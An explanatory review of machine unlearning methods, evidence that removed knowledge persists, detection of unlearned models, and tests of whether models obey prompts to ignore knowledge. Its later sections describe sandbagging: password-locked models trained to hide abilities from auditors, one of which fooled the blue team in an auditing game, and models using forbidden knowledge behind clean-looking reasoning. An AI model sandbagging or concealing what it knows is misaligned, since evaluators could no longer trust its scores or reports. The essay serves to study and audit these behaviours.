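Unlearning methods typically start from two collections of text. The *forget set* contains what the model should lose, and the *retain set* stands for everything it should keep. Training then minimises

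total loss = L_forget + γ × L_retain

where a loss is a number that gets smaller as the model gets closer to a goal, and γ sets how much the retain set counts. If γ is too small, the model can meet the first goal by getting worse at everything. If γ is too large, it hardly changes. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that simply answers "I don't know", which in a sense has forgotten very well but is no longer useful.

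The simplest forget loss, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training by making a text less probable instead of more. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient ascent on its own soon ruins a model. It keeps pushing the weights just as hard after the text's probability has fallen almost to zero, so they drift further from their original values and the model ends up producing gibberish.

Their method, negative preference optimization or NPO, eases off as it succeeds. For a question *x* with the unwanted answer *y*, the forget loss is the average over the forget set of

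(2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where r = P_new(y | x) / P_original(y | x)

P_new is the probability that the model in training gives the answer, P_original is the probability that an untouched copy of the original gives it, r is P_new / P_original, and β is a setting. Differentiating the loss shows that NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but with its strength multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start, r is 1, so NPO is as strong as gradient ascent. With β set to 1, it drops to about 2% of that strength once the answer is a hundredth as probable as it was. With β at 0.1, it is still at 77% at that point, and as β approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent.

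Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns the biographies of 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. With earlier methods, it was hard to remove 10% of the authors without damaging the model. NPO combined with a retain loss gave reasonable results when 50% were removed.

RMU, short for representation misdirection unlearning, changes the model's activations instead of its answer probabilities. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) gives the full loss, which in the notation used here is

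‖M_new(x_forget) − c·u‖² + γ × ‖M_new(x_retain) − M_original(x_retain)‖²

M(x) is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model reads text *x*, and ‖ ‖² is a squared distance. The vector *u* is a random direction that stays fixed during training, and *c* sets how far along that direction the target lies. The first term moves the activations for all the unwanted text towards this one arbitrary target, and the second keeps the activations for other text where they were. Suppose a layer had only two activations, and questions about two different viruses produced (3, 1) and (−2, 4). After training, both questions might produce activations close to (5, 5), and the later layers could no longer distinguish them.

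An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes a forerunner called CUT, which used a computed target direction instead of a random one. It subtracted the model's activations for "You are an expert at" some subject from those for "You are a novice at" the same subject. CUT lowered the WMDP-Bio score of Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to what guessing would score, while the model's MMLU score fell by only 1.5 points. The team used general Wikipedia text as the retain set because CUT worked less well when the retained text was close in subject to the material to be forgotten, which they attributed to the model relearning what it had just lost.

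### Why the knowledge comes back

Relearning turned out to be a general problem. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites several studies in which a small amount of fine-tuning on the forget set quickly restored the knowledge. This alone is weak evidence that the knowledge had stayed in the weights, since the fine-tuning could simply have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a way to tell which had happened. An attacker fine-tunes the model on some of the removed facts and then tests it on others that can't be inferred from them. If the model recovers those too, they must have been in the weights all along. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, cite this work among the evidence that minimal fine-tuning can recover supposedly removed information.

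Fine-tuning on even harmless text can restore unlearned knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* describes a model that had unlearned facts about certain people. Fine-tuning it on questions about other people in the original format restored the facts, but fine-tuning it on differently formatted text about the same people did not. The explanation drawn from an earlier benchmark was that shared subject matter was the main cause. If the format matters more, part of what the model unlearned may be how to answer that type of question.

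Unlearning usually involves far less training than it took to build the network. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, NPO ran for 140 steps of four examples each. That is enough to stop the model from giving an answer, but it seems unlikely to remove everything in the network that produced the answer.

Experiments with very small networks show how this could happen. Many networks contain units that pass on a signal only when it exceeds a threshold, so training can silence a signal by moving the threshold while the computation that produces the signal continues. In *Hidden not Deleted* (2026), restoring one threshold to its old value partly exposed the hidden signal, though the paper cautions that large language models may not work the same way. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) erased one logical rule from a network and then fine-tuned it on unrelated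 rules. The weights moved back almost exactly along the path the erasure had taken, which looks more like undoing a change than learning something new.

There is similar evidence from language models. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) measured how unlearning had shifted the activations on identical inputs and used the difference as a steering vector. This recovered some of the knowledge without retraining, while random vectors recovered much less. The paper tuned the vector's strength to recover as much as possible, so the result is a worst case.

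RMU may do more than block the output. In *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a readout of hidden knowledge fell from 0.85 to 0.39 after RMU, close to the 0.35 it gave for things the model had never known. Yet in Shilov and colleagues' comparison, a model treated with RMU relearned biology from far less text than a model trained on filtered data. Both results could hold if RMU disrupts access to the knowledge at a few layers, which would hide it from the readout but let a little retraining restore it.

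Quick relearning is therefore fairly good evidence that some knowledge remained. Slow relearning, as in Deep Ignorance's filtered models, is weaker evidence that the knowledge is absent, partly because suppression can itself slow relearning. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) trained a network on an artificial grammar, then used fine-tuning to suppress some of its rules. The longer the suppression lasted, the longer relearning took. For the simplest rules, the suppressed network needed more steps than a network starting from random weights, because it first had to undo the suppression.

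A fact removed by unlearning can sometimes be recovered without retraining, by inferring it from related facts the model still knows. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Wei, Niu and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that has lost the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano but still knows that it has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters. To test for this, they asked unlearned models about facts surrounding the target, kept those the models affirmed with enough confidence, and had a stronger language model judge whether the target followed from them. They concluded that standard tests overestimate unlearning. Their standard is stricter than Zhang and colleagues'. A model retrained without any sentence calling Mount Fuji a volcano could make the same inference, so a model that had unlearned the fact perfectly in Zhang's sense might still fail Wei's test.

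A developer can also plan for removal in advance, as with the removable parameters in selective gradient masking. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that stores what it learns from the Harry Potter books in a part the developer can switch off. With that part off, the model matched one retrained without the books. Most existing models don't have a part like this.

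### Telling an unlearned model from its original

Chen and colleagues asked whether an outsider could detect that a model had gone through unlearning, even from its answers to questions unrelated to the removed subject. They posted the study in June 2025 and presented it in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. They were concerned that an attacker choosing among many open models could save effort by attacking only those with removed knowledge to recover.

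They applied RMU and NPO separately to four chat models, with WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material as the forget set. One method did much more damage than the other.

| Model | WMDP-Bio: original | After RMU | After NPO | MMLU: original | After RMU | After NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.7% | 30.6% | 24.8% | 58.5% | 57.5% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 38.8% | 26.9% | 63.4% | 59.6% | 54.6% |
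| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.5% | 29.7% | 39.4% | 77.6% | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Yi-34B | 74.0% | 30.8% | 32.9% | 72.4% | 70.6% | 41.5% |

For each model and method, the team collected the original and unlearned versions' answers to 2,900 WMDP questions and 2,900 MMLU questions. They trained a classifier to identify which version had produced an answer, then tested it on 355 new questions each from WMDP, MMLU and UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chat requests. One kind of classifier used only the text of the answer. Another used the activations from just before the model turns them into word probabilities, so it required access to the weights.

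The study's abstract reports accuracy of over 90% even on unrelated questions. The table gives the results for those questions, where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | RMU, text: MMLU | RMU, text: UltraChat | RMU, activations: MMLU | RMU, activations: UltraChat | NPO, text: MMLU | NPO, text: UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 53.7% | 50.1% | 98.6% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
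| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.9% | 67.6% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.9% | 65.1% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 99.7% | 99.4% |
| Yi-34B | 95.8% | 87.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 98.9% | 99.2% |

The claim holds for activations and for NPO. For text from RMU models, it holds in only one of eight cases, Yi-34B on MMLU, and for Zephyr-7B the classifier's accuracy was close to chance. On WMDP questions, where RMU models often produce incoherent text, the text classifier was right at least 90% of the time for all four models.

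NPO is easy to detect because it changes the model so much. Asked an ordinary question about public health, the NPO version of Yi-34B produced a string of placeholder symbols that should never appear in an answer. On MMLU questions, its answers shared almost no words with the original model's, scoring 0.016 on a 0-to-1 measure of word overlap, compared with 0.249 for the RMU version. A reader could tell without a classifier that something had happened to the model, but might suspect a software fault before suspecting unlearning.

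RMU leaves a subtler trace, mostly in the layers it edits. The team compared the two versions of Yi-34B along the direction in which activations varied most. They found a shift at layers 13 to 15, the layers RMU had changed, but no clear shift at the end of the network. The trace was still present there in a more tangled form, which the activation classifier learned to detect.

Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. It was notably easier to detect in Yi-34B, but no easier in Qwen2.5-14B than in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The four models also come from different developers, and the team used different RMU settings for each, so size is only one possible explanation for the differences.

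### What an auditor would need

The classifier learned from thousands of answers labelled "original" or "unlearned". An outside auditor with both versions of the model could label answers this way but would hardly need the classifier, because comparing the versions' WMDP scores would reveal the difference. Detection is harder for an auditor who has one model and no original to compare it with.

The study partly addresses this by testing classifiers on models they had not been trained on. A classifier trained on Zephyr-7B's activations was about 99% accurate on Qwen2.5-14B and Yi-34B, and 75% accurate on Llama-3.1-8B. One trained on Llama's activations was little better than guessing on the other three. (The study's text puts the transfer accuracy of the better classifiers at 82% or more, but its table includes two results of 75%.) An auditor could therefore apply unlearning to a few open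 models, train a classifier on them and use it on a suspect model with some hope of success. In these tests, however, the models had all unlearned the same subject by the same method, and half of the questions were about that subject.

A bigger problem is that Chen and colleagues compared each unlearned model only with its original. Fine-tuning a model on legal contracts or customer-service chats would also shift its activations, and a classifier that has seen only originals and unlearned copies might label any altered model "unlearned". Without a comparison copy given the same amount of ordinary fine-tuning, the results show that a classifier can recognise a particular change to a model, but not that it can distinguish unlearning from other changes.

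In one respect, the text results understate what an auditor could do, because the percentages are for single answers and an auditor can ask many questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary chat, the classifier was right about 67.6% of answers. At that rate, a majority vote over 100 answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time if the errors were independent and equally common for both versions. Real errors are probably correlated, though, and extra questions would hardly help with Zephyr-7B, where the classifier was right only 50.1% of the time. The team also tried counting a question as correct if the classifier was right about any of five attempts, but a classifier that flipped a coin each time would score 97% by that measure.

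Someone who knows that a model has been through unlearning may also be able to find out what it lost. On WMDP questions, RMU made the models less certain of their next word, while NPO often made them almost completely certain of a meaningless one. Using such signs, Chen and colleagues could distinguish questions about the removed subject from others more than 70% of the time. *Watch the Weights* (2025) does better for open models by examining how fine-tuning changed the weights. It needs none of the fine-tuning data and flagged a median of 91% of questions about unlearned content, with few false alarms. Trying to delete someone's details after a privacy request could therefore reveal that the model once had them.

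In all of these tests, a separate program that researchers trained or wrote detects the unlearning. It analyses the unlearned model's text, activations or weights, so the model doesn't need to be able to recognise that it has undergone unlearning.

### Admitting ignorance after unlearning

A model that has unlearned a subject could say that it doesn't know. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) examined how often this happens. They call unlearning honest if the model stays useful and truthful on what it keeps, loses what it should lose, and consistently acknowledges its limits when asked about the lost material. An answer about that material counts as dishonest if the model confidently reproduces the forgotten fact, invents a substitute, or says it doesn't know and then takes that back when asked again.

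"Lie" is a strong word for some of this behavior, because a model that invents an answer when the real one has been removed may have no accurate belief to conceal. The definition describes what the model outputs, so a model can fail to meet it by mistake.

The team compared nine methods on Zephyr-7B and Llama 3 8B, using WMDP-Bio to test forgetting. When asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the model made up a description of the drug after RMU and repeated meaningless tokens after NPO. The table shows how often models refused to answer or admitted uncertainty when asked about the forgotten material, and how often they did so both at first and when asked a follow-up.

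| Model | Refused or admitted uncertainty | Did so both times |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.3% | 63.0% |

RMU removed most of the model's measurable knowledge of the subject but did not make it more likely to answer that it didn't know. A user of such a model would get an invented or incoherent answer far more often than a warning.

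When Gu and colleagues trained a model to say "I don't know" without using RMU, it often claimed ignorance but still scored well on multiple-choice questions about the same material, like the concealing model in the earlier example about the president of 1936. After RMU, the model's ignorance was real, but it kept to its answer in only about 40% of cases when asked again.

Multiple-choice tests can make an unlearned model look self-aware when it isn't. Gu and colleagues added a fifth option, "I don't know", and models treated with NPO often chose it. When the team replaced that option with "I like the weather in California", the models often chose that too. After the options were shuffled, the NPO models chose "I don't know" only 19.2% of the time and the weather sentence 17.7%, close to the 20% expected from guessing. The models had apparently been avoiding the first four positions.

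Gu and colleagues' remedy, ReVa, modifies RMU. They took 20 questions that an RMU model had declined to answer and extracted the direction in its activations associated with declining. They then trained the model further, pushing its activations for the forgotten material towards that direction instead of a random one. This took about six minutes on two graphics processors. As the table shows, the resulting answers held up better when the model was asked a second question. ReVa didn't help with multiple choice, where the model picked "I don't know" only 7.2% of the time, slightly less than after RMU alone.

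ReVa makes an unlearned model more useful to an honest user, but it is weak evidence that the model knows what it has forgotten. The training links a subject to a state that produces refusals, and that link could form whether or not the model still knew the subject. The model that hadn't forgotten still claimed ignorance, which shows that this can happen. A simple check would be to apply ReVa to an ordinary model. If that model declined just as often, its refusals could not come from recognizing a gap in its knowledge.

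An incoherent answer doesn't identify unlearning either. *Confess What You Know* (2026) shows several models' answers to one question about an invented author. The paper's gold-standard model for forgetting began repeating itself, one unlearned model gave a made-up detail, and another gave an uncertain answer. This is only one question, but it suggests that even ideal forgetting may not produce a clear "I don't know".

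### Can a model report its own unlearning?

No published study appears to have compared how unlearned models and the original models answer when asked whether someone has removed knowledge from them. In the closest research, experimenters briefly change a model's activations and ask whether it notices.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight open-weight models, and none did better than chance at saying whether someone had altered their computation. The controls included sham trials with no alteration, random alterations with a similar effect, and an observer that saw only the model's text. A model had to beat that observer to show that it was using information that wasn't in the text.

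Other studies are more encouraging. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) recounts Jack Lindsey's finding that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could often detect and name a concept he had inserted into their activations. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could also detect such insertions, especially with a helpful prompt.

Some positive results may come from a bias towards saying yes. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that inserting a vector made Llama-3.1-8B more likely to answer yes to any question, which fully explained its apparent ability to detect the change. In the Qwen study, answers to unrelated control questions shifted less than answers to questions about introspection, so this bias probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Hahami and colleagues also tried a task where the bias could not help, in which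 they altered one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. It was right up to 88% of the time, against 10% by guessing, but only when they made the change in an early layer.

Unlearning might be harder for a model to notice than any of these changes. An inserted vector disturbs a network that otherwise works as usual, so the model could compare the disturbance with the rest of its computation. Unlearning alters the weights permanently, and the model has no memory of how it processed biology before. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) studies a closer case, training models to report how a change to their weights had altered their behaviour. The models needed special training to do this, and that training would have to leave out any hint that the change was unlearning.

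Hahami's locating task suggests a better question than whether anyone has removed something from the model. Researchers could name ten subjects and ask which one is missing, so a habit of saying yes would not help the model. They would also need Ferrara's text-only observer for comparison, because if a model treated with RMU started to produce gibberish about viruses, it could infer from its own words that something had gone wrong with its knowledge of biology, but so could anyone else who read the transcript.

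## Asking a model to ignore what it knows: forecasting tests

A tester who can't change a model's training data or weights can still tell it, in the prompt, to ignore everything it knows about events after a certain date. The model keeps all its knowledge and, unlike a filtered or unlearned model, can read about the restriction in its prompt. Researchers have tried this mostly in forecasting tests, where it would save a lot of time if it worked.

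Forecasts can take months or years to score, so many researchers use *backtesting*, which means asking the model about events that have already happened. This is fair if the events fall after the model's knowledge cutoff. But new models have recent cutoffs, which leaves few suitable questions. A comparison of several models can only use questions that resolved after the latest of their cutoffs.

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a way around this shortage that they call *simulated ignorance*. The tester asks the model older questions and tells it to answer as if it didn't know what happened next. In *true ignorance*, the model doesn't know because the event happened after its training data ended.

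### How knowing the outcome spoils a forecast

Li and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. One of the questions was whether any new country would join NATO in 2023. Finland joined that April, after the Hungarian and Turkish parliaments approved its membership in March. The model put the probability at 100%, and its written reasoning mentioned that both parliaments had approved Finland's membership.

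The study scored each forecast with the *Brier score*,

B = (p − y)²

where *p* is the probability the model gives, and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Gemini's answer scored a perfect 0. If an honest forecast at the end of 2022 would have been 60% (an invented figure), it would have scored 0.16.

*Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that a vague memory of the outcome also helps a lot. If the memory moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way from the forecast the model would have made without it to the truth, the Brier score falls by a fraction *w*(2 − *w*). When *w* is one half, the NATO forecast rises from 60% to 80% and its score falls from 0.16 to 0.04. This is three quarters of the improvement that full knowledge of the outcome would give, although a forecast of 80% still expresses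 uncertainty.

Backtesting can also reveal an answer to a model that has no memory of it. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can rule out "yes", because the tester already has the answer and the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026.

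### The gap that remained

Li and colleagues gave nine models 470 yes-or-no questions (477 in the abstract) from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. About 200 of the questions resolved before April 2024, the earliest cutoff among the models, so every model had probably read about the outcomes. The rest resolved after January 2025, the latest cutoff. They asked each question three times and averaged the forecasts. They always told the models to ignore what they knew from after 1 January 2023, a date before any of the questions had resolved. If this instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on the early and late questions.

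All nine models did better on the early questions. The instruction made their early forecasts worse, as it should, but closed only 48% of the gap between early and late scores. The study gives average scores of 0.11 for early questions and 0.24 for late ones (lower is better), apparently without the instruction. On those figures, the instruction would have raised the early score to only about 0.17.

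The instruction closed 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. The team suspects that events with heavy news coverage, such as elections, are harder for a model to set aside.

They also asked the models to reason step by step before answering, and compared ordinary models with *reasoning models*, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. The table shows how much worse the late scores were than the early ones when the models had the instruction.

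| Models | Gap when answering directly | Gap when asked to reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Three reasoning models | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Six other models | 0.064 | 0.067 |

Asking the models to reason didn't help, and the reasoning models had larger gaps than the others. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning rewards both acceptable-looking reasoning and correct answers, so a model learns to produce reasoning that leads to an outcome it remembers, but the study doesn't test this. The reasoning models may also have remembered more, and so had more to suppress. They were GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, while the other six included a model with only 20 billion parameters.

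### Reasoning that mentions no later facts

The NATO answer openly broke the rule, but most answers didn't. GPT-4o checked the models' written reasoning for information from after the limit and found none in 98.8% of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2% of the other models'. On a sample of 36 answers, it agreed with human checkers 94% of the time.

The open violations are too rare to explain the gap. If later facts had improved 2% of the forecasts by 0.25 each, the average score would have changed by only 0.005, so most of the advantage must have come from answers whose reasoning looked acceptable.

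In one of those answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro considered whether Russia and Ukraine would have a lasting ceasefire by January 2024. It reasoned that ceasefires within a year are relatively rare, started at 10–20% and settled on 4%. There was no ceasefire. A careful forecaster might have made the same adjustment, so we can't tell from this answer alone whether the model used what it knew, and the effect is visible only across many questions.

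*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) splits a model's stated reasons into separate claims, dates each claim, and estimates how much it contributed to the prediction. This method gives more detail than a pass or fail, but like any method that looks for leaks in the reasoning, it can't count knowledge that influenced the forecast without appearing in the stated reasons.

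### Were the late questions harder?

The models might have done worse on the late questions because those questions were harder. To check, Li and colleagues looked at the forecasts people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks after each question opened. People scored 0.232 on the early questions and 0.243 on the late ones, a difference of 0.011. The models' gaps under the instruction were six to nine times as large.

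The human forecasts can't show whether the model used knowledge it was told to ignore, because people could use the news available when each question opened. A model that followed the instruction would have to forecast everything from the start of 2023. The early questions all resolved within about 16 months of that date, but the late ones resolved more than two years after it, so the model might do worse on the late questions even if it followed the instruction.

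A second check avoids this problem by comparing two models on the same questions, from the last three months of 2024. GPT-5.1, with a cutoff of September 2024, scored 0.204 (lower is better). DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136; the study gives its cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. On questions that resolved after both cutoffs, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. If both models had ignored everything after 2022, DeepSeek's later cutoff should not have helped it. Each model's scores also worsened sharply around its own cutoff.

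This is good evidence that DeepSeek used knowledge it was told to ignore, but not necessarily that it remembered the outcomes. A model with a later cutoff has also read more of the background news. Zhang and Stadie tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of them still did better on the older questions, by as much as 0.061 on a related score. Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate remembered answers from fresher background knowledge. Using either would break the instruction, which ruled out everything after 2022, including background news from October 2024.

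To isolate the effect of remembering outcomes, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same documents, but removed the outcomes from one copy's documents. Training on a single document that stated the outcome improved a forecast's Brier score by about 0.01 on average, and training on 64 such documents improved it by 0.063.

Li and colleagues advise against backtesting with any question that resolved before a model's cutoff. Zhang and Stadie think such questions remain usable if the tester can estimate the leak, for example by comparing the model with a similar one that has an earlier cutoff. A model trained only on earlier text, like talkie, has nothing to ignore, but it would be too out of date to stand in for the model under test.

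Even the questions after the cutoff depend on knowing when a model's training data actually ends. Paleka and colleagues found that GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November 2023, the model correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. They note that the model could have guessed, because in October the press had discussed a possible visit.

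### Forgetting on request

Telling a model to ignore what it knows works better when the question asks directly for the fact to be ignored. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that three models switched to the older answer about 82.5% of the time on direct questions, such as who is president, but only about 19.2% of the time when the later event affected the answer indirectly. For example, a model told to answer as if it knew nothing after 2018 should say that the Tokyo Olympics will be held in 2020. To do so, it has to ignore the pandemic that delayed the Games to 2021, even though the question doesn't mention the pandemic.

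Reasoning models did much better on these indirect questions. With one version of the instruction, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 72% of the time and OpenAI's o3 48%, compared with about 15% for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. The task differs from Li and colleagues', which may explain why the results seem to conflict. A model choosing between 2020 and 2021 can use the fact that the Games take place every four years to pick 2020, but it has no similar rule for finding the probability it would have given to Finland joining NATO.

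An earlier study examined the internals of models trained to forget on request. Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024), in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models to answer "forgot" when a question concerned something the prompt had marked to be forgotten. Asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, a model was supposed to say "forgot" if the prompt marked "Paris" and answer normally if it marked "Japan". Before this training, simply instructing the models to do this never produced the right reply.

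The team then used the *logit lens*, which converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. In the Eiffel Tower example, "Paris" appeared in the middle layers whether or not the prompt had marked it, and "Forgot" replaced it only in the last layer. The team describes this as pretending to forget, though the training rewarded only the final word and did nothing to discourage computing the answer in earlier layers.

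The evidence for this pattern is limited. Average scores were modest on the team's measure of how consistently the correct answer appeared across layers, and the models tested are now old. Li and colleagues' results would fit the same explanation, but their study recorded only forecasts and written reasoning, so it can't show what happened inside the models.

### Knowing the limit and obeying it

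A model told to ignore what it knows after a certain date may state that limit correctly and then break it. In an example from *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026), the prompt told a model that its memory ended in December 2002 and asked it to define "flash mob", a term from 2003. The model first wrote, "My knowledge is limited to information available before 2003." It then gave the modern definition, including a reference to social media.

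Requiring a model to state its cutoff before answering helps somewhat. Asai and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B on 900 historical events that it could date correctly. They told it to assume a knowledge cutoff at or before the year of each event and asked whether the event had ever occurred, so the right answer was no. It answered correctly 72% of the time with the basic instruction and 82% when it first had to state its cutoff. When it also had to list relevant facts with their dates, it answered correctly about 90% of the time.

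A model can state the date limit by copying it from the prompt, but to obey it, the model has to identify which of the things it knows came later and work out how it would have answered without them. It can fail at this unintentionally, so a broken limit is not in itself evidence of deliberate concealment.

Training can make models follow the instruction more closely, at least in what they write. In *TEMPO*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) trained two Qwen models to predict share returns, athletes' salaries and court decisions. The model produced several answers to each question. If any answer cited a fact from after the cutoff, each answer's reward depended only on how few such facts it cited; otherwise, it depended mainly on accuracy. The share of claims that relied on later facts fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

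Accuracy rose in five of the six combinations of model and task. Zhang and Stadie attribute this to better reasoning from legitimate evidence. That is possible because the training also rewarded accuracy, but the reward would also favour a model that used a remembered outcome and left it out of its stated reasons. They tested untrained models on questions from after the cutoff, and those models scored lower than the trained ones had on older questions. Testing the trained models on the same later questions would show whether the improvement remained when there was no outcome to remember.

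## Telling missing knowledge from hidden knowledge: an auditing game and later tests

In a forecasting test, a model may use knowledge that the tester told it to ignore. A test for dangerous abilities can fail in the opposite way, because a model may know an answer and not give it. An auditor who sees a low score has to work out whether the model can't answer or is sandbagging, which means withholding answers it knows, either by choice or because its developer trained it to. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares a developer that hides its model's abilities from auditors to Volkswagen, which hid its cars' high emissions.

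Forensic psychologists face a similar problem with people, as *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains. They ask a person multiple-choice questions about something the person claims not to know. Someone who really doesn't know will score about as well as guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the person recognised the right answers and avoided them. On 100 questions with four options each, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and ten or fewer only about once in 7,000 tries.

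Models told to underperform don't always do so by avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports a pilot study in which Llama-3-8B, when told to do badly, favoured certain positions, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and option F 26.1%. If the right answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that does this scores about the same as one that guesses. So although a score far below chance is strong evidence of hidden knowledge, a score at chance could mean that the knowledge is either hidden or missing.

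### Models that need a password

Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model possesses a capability if some reasonable prompt would bring it out, even if ordinary prompts don't. For translating French words, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator, but it couldn't include a French–English dictionary, because that would supply the ability. One successful prompt shows that a model possesses a capability, but repeated failures can't show that it doesn't, since someone may still find a better prompt.

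To test elicitation methods, the researchers needed models that they knew had particular abilities. They made *password-locked* models by training each one on a strong model's answers when the question included a password and on a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. In one case, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write code as badly as a 1-billion-parameter model unless the prompt included the password.

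The team then tried to recover the hidden abilities without using the password. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good solution often restored most of the lost performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model much less to learn from than a whole solution. Training on one type of problem also improved performance on others. When the team had only poor examples but could grade the model's attempts, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, as long as the examples weren't too poor.

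These researchers knew that every model had something to recover. An auditor usually doesn't know whether a model does, and has to avoid mistaking a weak model for one with hidden knowledge.

### The auditing game

The UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI tested this harder problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025). Two teams of three or four people competed. The red team made five models, some of them password-locked. The blue team received the models and their test scores and had to identify which ones were sandbagging.

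For a model to count as sandbagging, the password had to raise its score on at least one test by 10 percentage points or more. The improvement had to be repeatable and statistically significant, and the password couldn't contain any help with the task. A benign model could score no more than five points below the public model it came from. The researchers say they needed this limit because they couldn't reliably verify that a weakened model had really lost an ability.

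The tests covered general reasoning, coding, graduate-level science, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. The blue team could examine the models' weights and compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model they knew to be benign. They couldn't compare the five models with one another or try to work out which public models they came from. To win, they had to give each sandbagger a probability of at least 90% and each benign model at most 50%.

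The blue team had 160 person-hours in phase one, when they couldn't train the models, and another 80 hours in phase two, when they could. The table shows the team's estimated probability that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on the hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
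| Maple | Benign, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign: the reference model, padded with layers that did nothing | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified only Oak correctly in phase one, and only Cedar and Maple in phase two. It was partly lucky with Oak, because it most strongly suspected the model of sandbagging on the reasoning test, where Oak wasn't sandbagging. Someone tossing a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, so five models are too few to estimate how often such audits fail. The researchers also suspect that the blue team exaggerated its probabilities, because the rules required extreme ones to win. The game is more useful for showing how each method went wrong.

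### Reading, prompting and probing

Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the red team had trained it to imitate the small reference model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list that included five trombones, Cedar counted the trombones as one and answered 8. With the password, it correctly answered 11. The blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's transcripts and concluded in phase one that it was "the only model that should be deployed".

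Reading transcripts also produced false alarms. An AI agent helping with the reading noticed that Baobab had scored 49.9% on the science questions, and suggested that Baobab might be aiming for an inconspicuous 50%. The team grew suspicious of Yew because it kept repeating commands that had already failed. Yew was the reference model in disguise, but it looked like a larger model, so the team had expected it to perform better.

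In an easier practice game, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts, with no false alarms. That sandbagger had been trained on examples of a model following instructions to perform badly, and some of its errors were obviously deliberate.

Most phase-one verdicts came from trying different prompts and looking for surprising improvements. The team tried worked examples and sixteen standing instructions, including Bible verses, which they didn't expect to help a benign model. Oak improved by eight points on the hacking puzzles, which was a real clue. But irrelevant prompts also raised the benign models' scores, and Cedar improved less than Yew.

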